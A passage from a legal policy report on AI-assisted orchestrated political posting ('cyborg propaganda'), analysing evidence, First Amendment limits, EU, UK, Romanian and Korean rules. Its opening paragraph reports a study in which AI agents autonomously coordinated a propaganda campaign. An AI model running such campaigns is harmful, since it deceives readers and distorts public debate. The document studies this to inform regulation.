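Knowing who their teammates were had almost the same effect on the operators as planning together. The share of their reposts that went to other operators rose from 82 percent to 96 percent when they knew their teammates, and was 94 percent when they also planned. The density of their network, the proportion of possible connections they made, rose from 0.74 to 0.89 in both cases. The clearer sign of planning was that pairs of operators reposted more of the same material. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team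 later found consistent results with 500 agents.

This result makes it harder for a court to infer a prior agreement from close cooperation. Operators who had discussed nothing behaved much like operators who had held meetings, so a plaintiff would need other evidence of an agreement, such as the plus factors that antitrust courts use. But the simulation doesn't show that the operators were independent. The researchers gave all ten the same instructions, as an organiser would in a directive, and even those who knew only their goal wrote posts far more alike than the ordinary users did. Similar behaviour may therefore be better evidence of a common source than of an agreement among the posters.

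The subjects were also programs, with no friends to embarrass and no other demands on their time, and they pursued their goal at every step. Human supporters often ignore an app, as most Act.IL users did, so knowing who else is taking part might affect them much less.

### What records can prove, and who can demand them

Some legally important facts can't be determined from public posts. In variant B, the result under election law depends on whether the candidate's staff made a request to the outside group before anyone posted. A perfect detector could identify all 5,000 posters without showing whether the staff made that request or the group acted alone.

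Records can provide the missing evidence. An email or contract could show who requested the campaign and who paid for it. Payment records would distinguish variant C from variant B, and recruitment messages would show what supporters knew about the organiser and one another. The app's logs may be the most useful, because investigators could match each draft and its delivery time with a published post. The logs would also show how much supporters changed their drafts, and could clear people a detector had flagged by mistake.

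Different investigators can demand these records at different stages:

- Anyone can send the FEC a sworn complaint. If four commissioners vote to investigate, the agency can subpoena documents and testimony from the campaign, the outside group and the vendor, and ask a court to enforce the subpoenas.
- Federal prosecutors can use a grand jury to subpoena records and witnesses before they charge anyone. To search an office or seize a phone, they normally need a warrant based on probable cause.
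- The FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers can demand documents and testimony before they file a civil case. The recipient can challenge the demand in court, as Media Matters did. State attorneys general often have similar powers under consumer protection law.
- A private plaintiff must usually file a lawsuit first, and judges often postpone demands for evidence until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. The plaintiff can then demand records from the defendants, subpoena the vendor and question witnesses under oath.

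Platforms can examine their own login, device and timing data at any time, but they can't compel an organiser to hand over a contract. Outside researchers have to rely on public data or whatever access a platform or the law gives them. Federal privacy law generally bars platforms from giving private litigants the contents of users' private messages, so a plaintiff usually has to get them from the sender or a recipient.

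Statistics are most useful early in this process. A sudden cluster of posts making the same unusual argument, from people with no visible connection, could support a complaint or persuade an agency to ask questions. This evidence would be stronger if the posts also appeared soon after a campaign's known directives. But the FEC must find probable cause before it can sue for a penalty, and a civil plaintiff normally has to prove that a violation is more likely than not. A 31 percent chance that a particular person used the app doesn't meet that civil standard, and even certainty that the person used it wouldn't prove that the candidate made a request.

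Insiders can provide evidence before anyone has the power to compel it. If an organiser sends prompts to 5,000 people, any one of them can give a journalist a screenshot of the directive and the draft. The screenshot might show only the bland name of an outside group, but investigators would know from it which company's records to demand. An employee of the vendor or the campaign could reveal more, including who asked for the posts.

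## How far does the First Amendment protect directed and AI-written speech?

Even if a leaked directive or an app's logs prove that one organiser was behind 5,000 posts, a government acting on that proof must comply with the First Amendment. The amendment stops Congress from restricting freedom of speech, and courts apply it to the states as well. Both the organiser and the posters can claim its protection. How much protection they get depends more on what the law requires of them than on who or what wrote the posts. Courts rarely uphold bans on political speech but often uphold requirements to disclose who paid for it.

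### Speech that someone else writes, directs or pays for

Colorado once made it a felony to pay people to collect signatures for a ballot proposal. A group that wanted to deregulate the state's trucking industry had six months to collect 46,737 signatures and doubted that volunteers could do it. The state argued that the ban kept proposals without grassroots support off the ballot and removed a temptation to fake signatures.

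In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban on paid petition circulators. Someone who asks for a signature usually has to explain the proposal and argue for it, which the Court called "core political speech". Without paid circulators, the group would have had fewer people to speak for it and reached fewer voters. The trial judge had pointed out that the group could still spend its money on other kinds of advocacy, but the Court said the First Amendment also protects a speaker's right to choose the means they consider most effective.

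The Court said that the number of signatures already tested grassroots support. That answer is less useful to the organiser in variant C, who pays each poster $50. Colorado required signatures from tens of thousands of voters, whatever the circulators earned, but nobody checks support on social media that way, and readers may judge it by the number of posts. But the Court also rejected the idea that a state may quiet people because they can afford to hire help.

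The First Amendment also protects paid speakers. In *Riley v. National Federation of Blind* (1988), the Court wrote that a person is "no less a speaker because he or she is paid to speak". It struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their recent collections had gone to charity, holding that a state needs a strong justification to compel statements of fact as well as opinions.

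The Court said in *Hurley* (1995), a case about a parade in Boston, that speakers don't have to create every part of their message themselves. Someone who carries a printed placard or signs a form letter is expressing an opinion, even though an organisation chose the words. This weighs against an objection a state might raise, that Colorado's circulators talked to voters in their own words while someone posting a supplied text only pastes it.

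The First Amendment also protects people's right to organise. In 1958, the Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia quotes the Court's finding that earlier disclosures had exposed members to "economic reprisal, loss of employment, threat of physical coercion". The Court feared that disclosure would make it harder for members to pursue a "collective effort to foster beliefs". Coordination is therefore often a constitutional right, and a government that wants to regulate it needs a reason beyond the coordination itself, such as the value of the coordinated spending to a candidate.

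Foreign organisers have weaker rights. In 2012, the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling that Congress may bar most foreign citizens from spending money to elect or defeat American candidates. The ban covers even foreigners living in the country lawfully on temporary visas.

### Does it matter that a machine wrote the post?

Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the lawsuit proceed and said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that she did not rule the output unprotected. The company had failed to show why words generated by a language model are speech, but it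 could still invoke its users' right to receive them.

The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts that reasoning with a Georgia state court's suggestion that chatbot output could be expressive. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers another case, in which a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and is contesting OpenAI's free speech defence in federal court. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) found that the courts had given no definitive guidance as of July 2026.

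Opponents of protection usually argue that speech requires a speaker who means something. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in the Garcia case that language models produce text by statistical methods, without human intent. It drew a comparison with copyright law, which does not protect works that no human created. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) describes a related argument by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that a language model cannot assert anything, because losing credibility is not bad for it.

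Opponents reply that a chatbot's output can reflect the decisions of the people who create and use it. EFF, a digital rights group, made this argument in the same case and warned that, without protection, the government might ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, is also worried about letting the government decide what an AI may produce. Another argument is that the Supreme Court has long protected corporations' speech, although a corporation has no mind either (*The Disintegration of Free Speech*, 2026).

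Listeners also have rights, so speech can be protected even when its source has no rights. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that this argument has limits, because a sound, such as the crash of a falling tree, does not become speech just because someone hears it.

Most of this dispute concerns a person talking to a chatbot. In a cyborg campaign, a person publishes the text to other people, and even some sceptics accept that this makes a difference. Sarah Fisher, a philosopher Brown discusses, argues that users control too little of a model's output to count as its sole authors, but she accepts that people who copy the text into a social media post can adopt it as their own speech. TLPC's comparison with copyright is also unpersuasive here. Someone who reads another person's poem at a rally gains no copyright in it, but the First Amendment protects the reading.

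Brown asks what counts as adopting a text. A supporter who rewrites a draft, or who reads it, agrees and pastes it, has clearly adopted it. Adoption is less clear when a supporter taps "copy" without reading, or lets the app post automatically for months. But even an automatic post carries a message that the organiser chose, so the degree of adoption may matter more for deciding whose speech it is than for deciding whether the First Amendment applies.

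The closest court case concerns a mock campaign advertisement that Christopher Kohls posted online in 2024, a video in which he used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed a law against deceptive election content made with AI or other digital tools. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and held it unconstitutional in August 2025. Kohls had chosen the message and published it, and his use of AI did not remove his protection. An AI-written post under a supporter's own name should be at least as easy to defend, since it doesn't imitate anyone else.

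### Could a state ban orchestrated posts?

Courts would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny to a state law that banned people from publishing political messages supplied by an organiser. The state would have to prove that it had a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would serve it. In *Meyer*, the Court called Colorado's burden "well-nigh insurmountable", although the state had banned only paying petition circulators. A ban on paid posts would be very similar to Colorado's ban.

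The First Amendment protects a good deal of deception, so the state may need to show more than that hidden orchestration deceives readers. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three.

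Four of the six justices in the majority said that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. The other two applied a more lenient test and reached the same result. The government may still punish lies that cause recognised legal harm, such as lies told to obtain money. But federal appeals courts have since struck down Minnesota and Ohio laws against false statements in political campaigns.

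Posters often have a better defence than Alvarez had, because they may not have said anything false. Suppose a supporter sincerely posts that a tax bill would hurt small farms. Readers may wrongly assume that nobody prompted the post, but the supporter never said so. A court that protects outright lies about a medal is unlikely to let a state punish the supporter for that impression. If the AI added a story about a farm the supporter does not own, the story would be a lie, but *Alvarez* would probably protect it too unless it helped to defraud someone.

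Concealment is a much better reason for requiring disclosure. The four justices in *Alvarez* reasoned that other people can answer a lie with the truth, and suggested that the government could publish a database of medal winners. Critics of a cyborg campaign can't respond this way if they don't know it has an organiser. A rule that revealed the organiser would give them that fact and leave the posts online.

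### Spending limits and the Wisconsin investigation

Courts review limits on contributions, including coordinated spending, less strictly than they review bans. But after *NRSC v. FEC*, a legislature could not limit spending on an app merely because the app makes an opinion look more popular than it is.

Even a permissible limit has to define coordination clearly. A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits. Vagueness is particularly serious in laws on speech, because people who are unsure what the law prohibits may not say things they have a right to say. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

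In 2012, prosecutors in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, began a criminal investigation into whether Governor Scott Walker's campaign had illegally coordinated with conservative groups during a series of recall elections. The groups spent much of their money on issue advertisements, which discuss politics but do not tell people how to vote. The prosecutors suspected that coordination had turned the spending into unreported contributions.

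They used a John Doe investigation, in which a judge can compel evidence before anyone faces charges and order witnesses to keep the proceedings secret. In October 2013, officers searched several homes before dawn and took computers and phones. Wisconsin Club for Growth, one of the groups, said in a separate federal lawsuit that the investigation had largely shut down its political work. The secrecy order also made it harder for those under investigation to defend themselves in public.

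In *Two Unnamed Petitioners* (2015), the Wisconsin Supreme Court voted four to two to end the investigation and ordered prosecutors to return what they had seized. State law regulated spending for "political purposes", a phrase the majority considered too broad and too vague. To save the statute, the majority limited the phrase to express advocacy, such as "vote for Walker", and messages that no reasonable person could read as anything but an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. Coordinating on an issue advertisement was therefore legal, even if prosecutors could prove the coordination.

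Justice Shirley Abrahamson dissented, objecting that candidates and outside groups could now work together on issue advertisements without contribution limits. Her objection is strong because an advertisement that praises a candidate's record can be as useful to the campaign as one that ends with "vote for". But the searches also show how a broad definition can harm people who turn out to have broken no law.

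The ruling does not bind other states, and federal coordination rules still cover some messages that merely name a candidate near an election. Where a court adopts Wisconsin's line, a language model makes it very easy to keep posts on the permitted side. The organiser in variant B could instruct the app to praise the candidate and never mention voting, and the app would probably comply in nearly all of the 5,000 posts.

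Rules about ordinary people's online activity can also chill speech. In 1998, Leo Smith, who ran a small web design business in Connecticut, asked the FEC about a website he had made opposing his congresswoman. According to *Brief Amicus Curiae of Lee E. Goodman* (Goodman, 2023), the agency told him to count the domain registration, his hardware and the electricity as election spending, and to work out what share of his computer's cost belonged to the site. Goodman, a former FEC chair, uses the case to defend a broad internet exemption. That exemption goes too far when it covers a $250,000 payroll, but a rule that made 5,000 volunteers account for their use of an app would repeat the FEC's mistake.

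### Notices on each post

A legislature might require every supplied post to name the organiser. Courts usually apply "exacting scrutiny" to such disclosure rules in elections. The rule must have a substantial relation to an important government interest, and since 2021 the Supreme Court has also required narrow tailoring. In older cases such as *Meyer*, "exacting scrutiny" meant a test much closer to strict scrutiny.

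*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) is the main obstacle. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name. The Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature. The Court considered the ban a poor way to prevent fraud, partly because it also covered leaflets that contained nothing false, and thought most readers would learn very little from a private citizen's name.

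Posters in a cyborg campaign already use their own names, but the organiser is unnamed. Readers might learn a great deal from the organiser's name, especially if a company with money at stake is behind an apparently local movement. *McIntyre* is therefore a weaker defence for the organiser than it was for a woman handing out leaflets. But a law that made supporters publish the organiser's name would require them to attach a statement to their own political opinion, which would make *Riley* relevant.

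The Court considered a similar requirement in *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation, Inc* (1999). After losing *Meyer*, Colorado had ordered petition circulators to wear badges showing their names and whether they were volunteers or paid. A paid circulator's badge also had to name the employer. One organiser testified that name badges made potential circulators "afraid" when the issue was controversial. The Court struck down the name requirement because it exposed people at the moment when a listener's reaction could be most intense. It had no such objection to a sworn statement giving the circulator's name and address, which the state received later with the signatures.

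The justices did not decide whether the state could require the badge to say that a circulator was paid, and by whom. They observed that North Carolina made fundraisers identify their employers, a requirement that nobody challenged in *Riley*. A rule that paid posts carry a short notice naming the group that paid therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving. It would not force the poster to reveal a private address or add an argument the poster rejects. The case for requiring a notice on an unpaid post is weaker, because the supporter has no payment to disclose and may have made the text their own.

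The 1999 opinion also identified a problem with using reports in place of notices. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought that a public list of paid circulators would help voters judge a circulator's sincerity. The majority replied that voters would not have the list in front of them when a circulator approached. Someone scrolling through social media would not have a campaign finance report in front of them either. A notice on the post itself would be more useful to that reader, but it would also intrude more on the poster.

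Courts have been more willing to uphold required notices on advertisements that organisations publish themselves. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporations' independent election spending, but eight of the nine justices voted to uphold a requirement that a group identify itself in its advertisements for a film attacking Hillary Clinton. They reasoned that disclosure rules can burden speech but "do not prevent anyone from speaking".

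Several appeals courts have since allowed more detailed notices. In 2021, the First Circuit upheld a Rhode Island law that required some groups to name their five largest donors in their election advertisements. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit allowed San Francisco to require notices naming a committee's leading donors and, if any of those donors were also committees, the leading donors to those committees. Opponents complained that the names could take up much of a short video. The Supreme Court declined to hear the San Francisco case.

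Other courts have been less receptive. In 2023 the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, ruled for a Wyoming gun group that could not tell which donations the state considered related to a radio advertisement. *The First Amendment Right to Political Privacy, Chapter 7*, published by the law firm Wiley, describes lower courts as struggling to apply these precedents consistently. None of these decisions settles whether a state could require a private person's post to carry an organisation's donor notice. A donor list that can crowd out a video could easily be longer than a supporter's two-sentence comment.

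Moving the duty to social media companies would create another problem. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required large online platforms, including newspapers' websites, to publish information about political advertisements and keep records for the state. The Fourth Circuit ruled against the law in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), objecting that it placed the burden on publishers instead of advertisers. The law also suited its purpose poorly, because it covered paid advertisements while the Russian campaign had relied heavily on unpaid posts.

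Labelling a text only as AI-written would tell readers less than naming its organiser, since people also use AI on their own and organisers can hire humans to write drafts. Bartlomiej Chomanski and Lode Lauwaert, whose work Brown discusses, oppose any legal requirement to label AI-generated political content. They argue that officials would have an incentive to search hardest for AI in messages they dislike. Brown reports that Fisher favours labels but wants platforms to apply them voluntarily. The size of a compulsory label also matters. California's law would have required one large enough to fill the screen of Kohls's video.

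### Reports by the organiser

A rule is most likely to survive if it requires the organiser to report its identity, its spending and perhaps its main funders, without requiring people to add anything to their posts. In the 1999 Colorado case, the Court accepted that a state may require sponsors of a ballot proposal to reveal who they are and how much they spend on collecting signatures. It refused to let the state demand the name and earnings of every paid circulator, and quoted the trial judge's remark that "what is of interest is the payor, not the payees".

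The distinction suits variant C particularly well. The public could learn that a group spent $250,000 on 5,000 paid posts without learning the names of the 5,000 people who each earned $50. Federal candidate elections are somewhat different because the Court has long allowed detailed reports of campaign payments, partly to expose corruption. A new rule that named everyone who earned $50 would still be harder to justify than one that named the organiser.

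In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a California disclosure rule as too broad. The rule required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state said this helped it detect fraud, but evidence at trial showed that investigators hardly ever used the lists, which tens of thousands of charities had to provide. Exacting scrutiny does not require a state to choose the least intrusive rule, but it does not allow a state to collect so much private information mainly for its own convenience.

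A legislature could meet that standard more easily if it exempted small campaigns and asked only about money connected with the posts. It would also need to explain which donations count as connected, as Wyoming's experience shows. An organisation with one general fund may not know whether a particular donor paid for the app or for the office rent.

Demanding the app's logs is much more intrusive than requiring a financial report. In a case the Supreme Court decided on 29 April 2026, New Jersey's attorney general had ordered First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious organisation that counsels pregnant women, to produce 28 categories of documents that would have revealed most of its donors. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) explains that the Court unanimously allowed First Choice to challenge the demand in federal court before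 a state court had enforced it.

The Court reasoned that the harm begins when officials make the demand, because donors may stop giving and the organisation may soften its message. A promise to keep the names from the public does not remove that harm. The decision concerned the right to sue, so it did not settle whether the demand was lawful. But an organiser can use it to challenge a state investigator's demand before handing over supporters' names.

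The logs could identify people who joined the app and never posted, and record what supporters said about how their friends and neighbours vote. Those people have much the same interest in privacy as the NAACP's members, though supporters who have already published their opinions under their own names may have less to hide. An investigator would have a better chance of enforcing a demand for contracts, directives and payments, with supporters' names removed until there was a specific need for them.

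### What a legislature could do about each variant

The table gives the likely constitutional result if a legislature adopted each rule. The notice would name the organiser, and the report would cover the organiser's identity and spending but not the names of posters.

| Variant | Ban on the posts | Cap on the organiser's spending | Notice on each post | Report by the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
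| A: candidate's committee, unpaid posters | Invalid | Invalid | Doubtful | Valid |
| B: outside group at the candidate's request, unpaid posters | Invalid | Valid as a contribution limit | Doubtful | Valid |
| C: as B, with posters paid $50 a post | Invalid | Valid as a contribution limit | Probably valid | Valid |
| D: company opposing a bill, unpaid posters | Invalid | Invalid | Doubtful | Probably valid |

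In variants B and C, the internet exemption may protect some of the group's spending under current rules, but the First Amendment does not clearly require an exemption that broad. Congress or the FEC could count the cost of the app, or the payments to posters, as a contribution when the group acts at the candidate's request. Goodman's brief suggests that regulating a website's overhead costs has little to do with preventing corruption. That argument is convincing for Leo Smith's home computer, but a candidate could plausibly feel indebted to a group that pays $250,000 for a campaign the candidate requested.

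The notice in variant A is doubtful mainly because of what it requires of volunteers. A candidate's committee has little claim to anonymity, and a law could probably require it to identify itself in the directives it sends them. Making a volunteer repeat that information to friends is harder to justify, particularly if the volunteer has changed the draft. A rule that required the app to include the notice in its draft but let the volunteer delete it would be easier to defend, although many presumably would delete it.

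Variant D raises no risk that a candidate will repay a favour, so the state would have to rely on the public's interest in knowing who is speaking. *The First Amendment Right to Political Privacy, Chapter 5* notes that the Supreme Court has supported this interest even for ballot measures. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down a ban on corporate spending to influence referendums, but said in a footnote that a state may require "identification of the source of advertising". The author regards such remarks as dicta, which are not necessary to the decision and do not bind later courts.

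*Harriss*, a lobbying decision that *Citizens United* cited with approval, gives firmer support for requiring a report in variant D. A state could require the company to disclose that it ran the app and how much it spent. The company could still object if the state also demanded a list of supporters or applied the rule to a trivial sum. Its objection to a short public report filed while legislators were still considering the bill would be much weaker.

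## How have other countries treated orchestrated posts by real people?

The European Union already requires some of the notices that an American legislature would have to defend under the First Amendment. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires every paid political advertisement to carry a label that names its sponsor and shows where readers can find its cost and the source of the money. The regulation covers posts by real people mainly when someone has paid for them.

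### Payment and personal opinion in the EU

The European Union's political advertising law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers messages by or on behalf of a political actor, such as a candidate or party, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a legislative or regulatory process. It therefore covers Variant D, the company's campaign against a bill, which American election law would not cover.

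To count as advertising, a message must also be of a kind that people normally pay for, be produced in-house by an organisation, or belong to a series of linked advertisements made under a contract. Even unpaid posts could meet that definition if the organiser hires a vendor to write 5,000 versions of one message. But the Regulation excludes political opinions that people express "in a personal capacity". According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, people should normally decide for themselves whether they are doing so. Authorities may also consider whether someone is speaking for another entity or is generally active in campaigning. A supporter who reads a draft and agrees with it has a good claim to be giving a personal opinion, and a stronger one than a supporter who publishes every draft unread.

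Unpaid supporters probably don't have to label their posts even if they lose that argument. Under another recital, the transparency rules do not apply to posts that a platform carries free of charge, unless a third party has paid the user. The civil liberties group Liberties (2025) similarly understood the Commission's draft guidance to treat unpaid posts by a party's own employees as political advertising that carries only some of the duties. The posts in variants A, B and D would therefore normally appear without the organiser's name.

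The $50 payments in variant C change the result, because an opinion is not personal if the speaker receives specific remuneration for expressing it. Each poster would probably have to publish a label naming the group, which the FEC does not require. Benefits in kind also count as remuneration, so the Victory App's top prize, a meeting with the candidate, might count if other people would have to pay for such a meeting.

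The vendor may have duties even when the posters have none. The Regulation exempts services that have no direct influence on an advertisement's content, such as printing, but software that writes the posts clearly does. A paid vendor would probably have to keep information about the sponsor and the money, which national authorities can request. They could then learn who commissioned the campaign without first winning a lawsuit. They would still need a reason to ask, because the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines to support the implementation of the Regulation* says the system depends on "truthful self-declaration" by the buyers of political advertising.

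The Regulation may even have made unpaid campaigns more attractive. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025 and blamed the new rules. Parties can still ask thousands of supporters to post on Facebook.

Data protection law is a more serious obstacle to the way these apps recruit. EU law gives special protection to information about political opinions, and an organiser usually needs the person's explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use it. When a supporter reports a neighbour's opinions to the app, the neighbour has not consented.

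### When does an AI-written post need a label?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public about a matter of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it. An amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but left Article 50's start date in place, as the law firm COBALT explains. The duty to disclose does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

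Kunst and colleagues argue that this kind of law cannot deal with cyborg propaganda because it relies on a distinction between humans and bots, and the citizen who approves each post legally launders its artificial origin. The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July make it much harder to avoid the law this way. They define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance, including the facts, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. "Cursory editorial approval" is not enough, so a supporter who taps "copy" has not reviewed the post under this definition.

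The organiser could have its own staff review the text, but only after the AI had finished. According to the guidelines, the exception no longer applies if AI substantively changes a text that a person has already approved. Approving one set of talking points and letting the software turn them into 5,000 posts would therefore probably not qualify. At two minutes per post, reviewing all 5,000 would take about 167 hours. Whoever took editorial responsibility would also have to publish their identity and contact details somewhere easy to find.

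The duty to disclose falls on the "deployer", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the AI system. In variant A that is the candidate's committee. In variants B and C it is the outside group, since the candidate's staff only asked for a campaign and made no decisions about the software. In variant D it is the company. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, but people who use it on behalf of a professional deployer are not. An organiser therefore can't avoid the duty just by handing the last step to volunteers.

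Making sure the label stays on the posts would be much harder. The European Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps to keep it visible, for example through contracts with those who distribute the text. The organiser could put "written with AI" in every draft and make supporters promise to leave it there, but they could still delete it. There may also be disputes about which posts the labelling rule covers. It almost certainly covers a public reply that gives reasons for opposing a tax, but not a post that only a small, closed group can read or a text too short to communicate any real fact or opinion.

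The guidelines do not bind the courts, and no court appears to have applied Article 50 to a coordination app. Even with full compliance, readers would not learn who the organiser was. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies face the lower of the two, so a small vendor with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

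### What must platforms do about manipulation?

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, including the risk of intentional manipulation. The article lists "inauthentic use" and automated exploitation only as examples, so a campaign that uses genuine accounts and hides its organiser could also count as manipulation. The DSA is broader here than Meta's rule, which requires false identities.

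A platform that finds such a risk must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) applies that duty to elections. But the DSA does not prohibit the 5,000 posts or require Facebook to remove them. Facebook could respond by changing what it recommends, or conclude that the campaign is too small to matter. The European Commission would have to show that Facebook's overall response was inadequate, which is much harder than proving that one organiser misled readers.

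Two reviews suggest that this system has not yet worked very well. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* found a "sobering picture" in the 2024 and 2025 elections in Romania, Germany and Poland. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* examined the platforms' reports on election risks and called for indicators that would let outsiders check whether the platforms' measures work. Platforms assess themselves, so their reports can omit an organiser's activity if the platforms have not looked for it.

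Since October 2025, Article 40 has let researchers approved by a national regulator request a platform's non-public data to study these risks. They might compare when the 5,000 supporters posted, or check whether the same accounts repeatedly replied to the same critics. Platforms must also let qualified researchers study public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so. But Article 40 gives no access to the organiser's app, which holds the directive and the drafts, and a platform may have no copy of either.

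### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is an example of a state acting after the vote. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who trailed far behind in most polls, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent. He had declared no campaign spending, and much of his support had grown on TikTok.

On 4 December the president's office released intelligence and police documents about the campaign. According to one, more than 100 influencers had received instructions through FameUp, a platform that connects advertisers with people with large followings. The script, which named no candidate, asked them to describe the qualities of an ideal president and add set hashtags. The rate was about €80 per 20,000 followers. Many comments under the videos then identified Georgescu as the person who fitted the description. The documents also reported that one TikTok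 user had paid about $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted Georgescu.

The influencers were real people using their own accounts, as in variant C, but their posts were less explicit. A viewer could not tell from a video alone that it was helping a candidate, or which one. That information came from the comments, and it was not clear who had organised them.

The Constitutional Court annulled the whole election two days after the documents appeared, when second-round voting had already begun abroad. The judges relied on the documents and found that one candidate had benefited from unmarked political advertising, undeclared funding and the abuse of social media algorithms. They concluded that this had distorted voters' choices and denied the other candidates an equal chance. They did not calculate how many votes had changed or need proof that Georgescu had an agreement with the influencers.

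Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money for the FameUp campaign to the National Liberal Party, whose own candidate came fifth. The party's communications agency reportedly said that it had ordered a campaign on a similar theme and that FameUp had changed the hashtag. So a mainstream party seems to have paid for posts that helped Georgescu, perhaps by accident. The campaign does not explain all of his support on TikTok, and prosecutors alleged in September 2025 that Russian-linked operations had also promoted him.

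The Snoop report makes the annulment harder to defend, because the Court acted before anyone had established who paid for one of the main campaigns described in the documents. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone and should set out the violations and evidence precisely. The electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 repeat election, which Nicușor Dan won.

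The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. According to EFF, they concern the risk "coordinated inauthentic manipulation" posed to TikTok's recommendation systems, and TikTok's policies on political ads and paid political content. EFF notes that TikTok's own risk report had devoted eight pages to elections and civic debate. Nearly two years later, the Commission does not appear to have announced a decision in the election case. TikTok made binding commitments about its advertising library in December 2025, but those settled a separate investigation.

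### Britain and the common plan

British law has a coordination rule that applies even when no candidate is involved. Campaign groups must keep their general election spending within legal limits. If several groups spend under a plan or other arrangement to achieve a common purpose, each must count the combined spending towards its own limit. Otherwise, one campaign could split into ten groups and spend ten times as much.

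A similar rule applied in the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, had a spending limit of £7 million. It paid more than £675,000 to a Canadian data firm, AggregateIQ, for online advertising by BeLeave, a youth group run by the student Darren Grimes. Vote Leave called the payments donations to an independent campaign. In July 2018 the Electoral Commission found that the two groups had worked to a common plan, and that Vote Leave had therefore exceeded its limit by almost £450,000.

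The Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000 and Grimes £20,000. Vote Leave later dropped its appeal and paid, but a judge overturned Grimes's fine in 2019. The police closed their criminal investigation in 2020 without charges. The case showed that regulators can penalise a common plan, though they took two years to do so and the referendum result stood.

The rule applies to organisations that spend money, so 5,000 volunteers who spend nothing would not become joint campaigners. If five groups shared the cost of the app, however, each might have to count the whole bill. The FEC's rule would not cover that arrangement if no candidate or party took part.

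Britain also comes closer than the EU to requiring the organiser's name on unpaid posts. Since November 2023, digital election material published on behalf of a candidate, a party or a registered campaign group has needed an "imprint", a notice naming its promoter, the person who causes it to be published. A committee that sends supporters finished text and asks them to post it arguably causes the publication, so variant A might need 5,000 imprints. A post that a supporter writes unprompted would not need one. It is unclear how much a supporter would have to rewrite a supplied draft before it no longer needed an imprint, and no court appears to have decided.

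### Automated clicks in South Korea

In South Korea, prosecutors proved a politician's part in an orchestrated campaign largely from digital records. Kim Dong-won, a blogger known as Druking, led a group that supported Moon Jae-in before the 2017 presidential election. The group used a program called KingCrab to click the approval and disapproval buttons under comments on Naver, the country's main news portal. Many of the accounts it used belonged to the group's members. The program's tens of millions of clicks moved favourable comments to the top of the page.

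Kim Kyoung-soo, a member of parliament close to Moon, denied knowing about the program. Prosecutors said Druking had demonstrated a prototype to him one evening in November 2016 at the group's office north of Seoul. Computer logs showed the program running during his visit. In private messages, Druking had sent Kim reports and lists of articles the group had worked on, and Kim had sent back links to news stories. The courts inferred that Kim had approved the operation and taken part in it.

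He was governor of South Gyeongsang province by the time he was convicted in January 2019. The Supreme Court upheld his two-year sentence in July 2021, and he lost his office. The appeal court had acquitted him of a separate election offence over an alleged offer of a diplomatic post. A pardon in December 2022 cancelled the rest of his sentence, and he regained his political rights in 2024.

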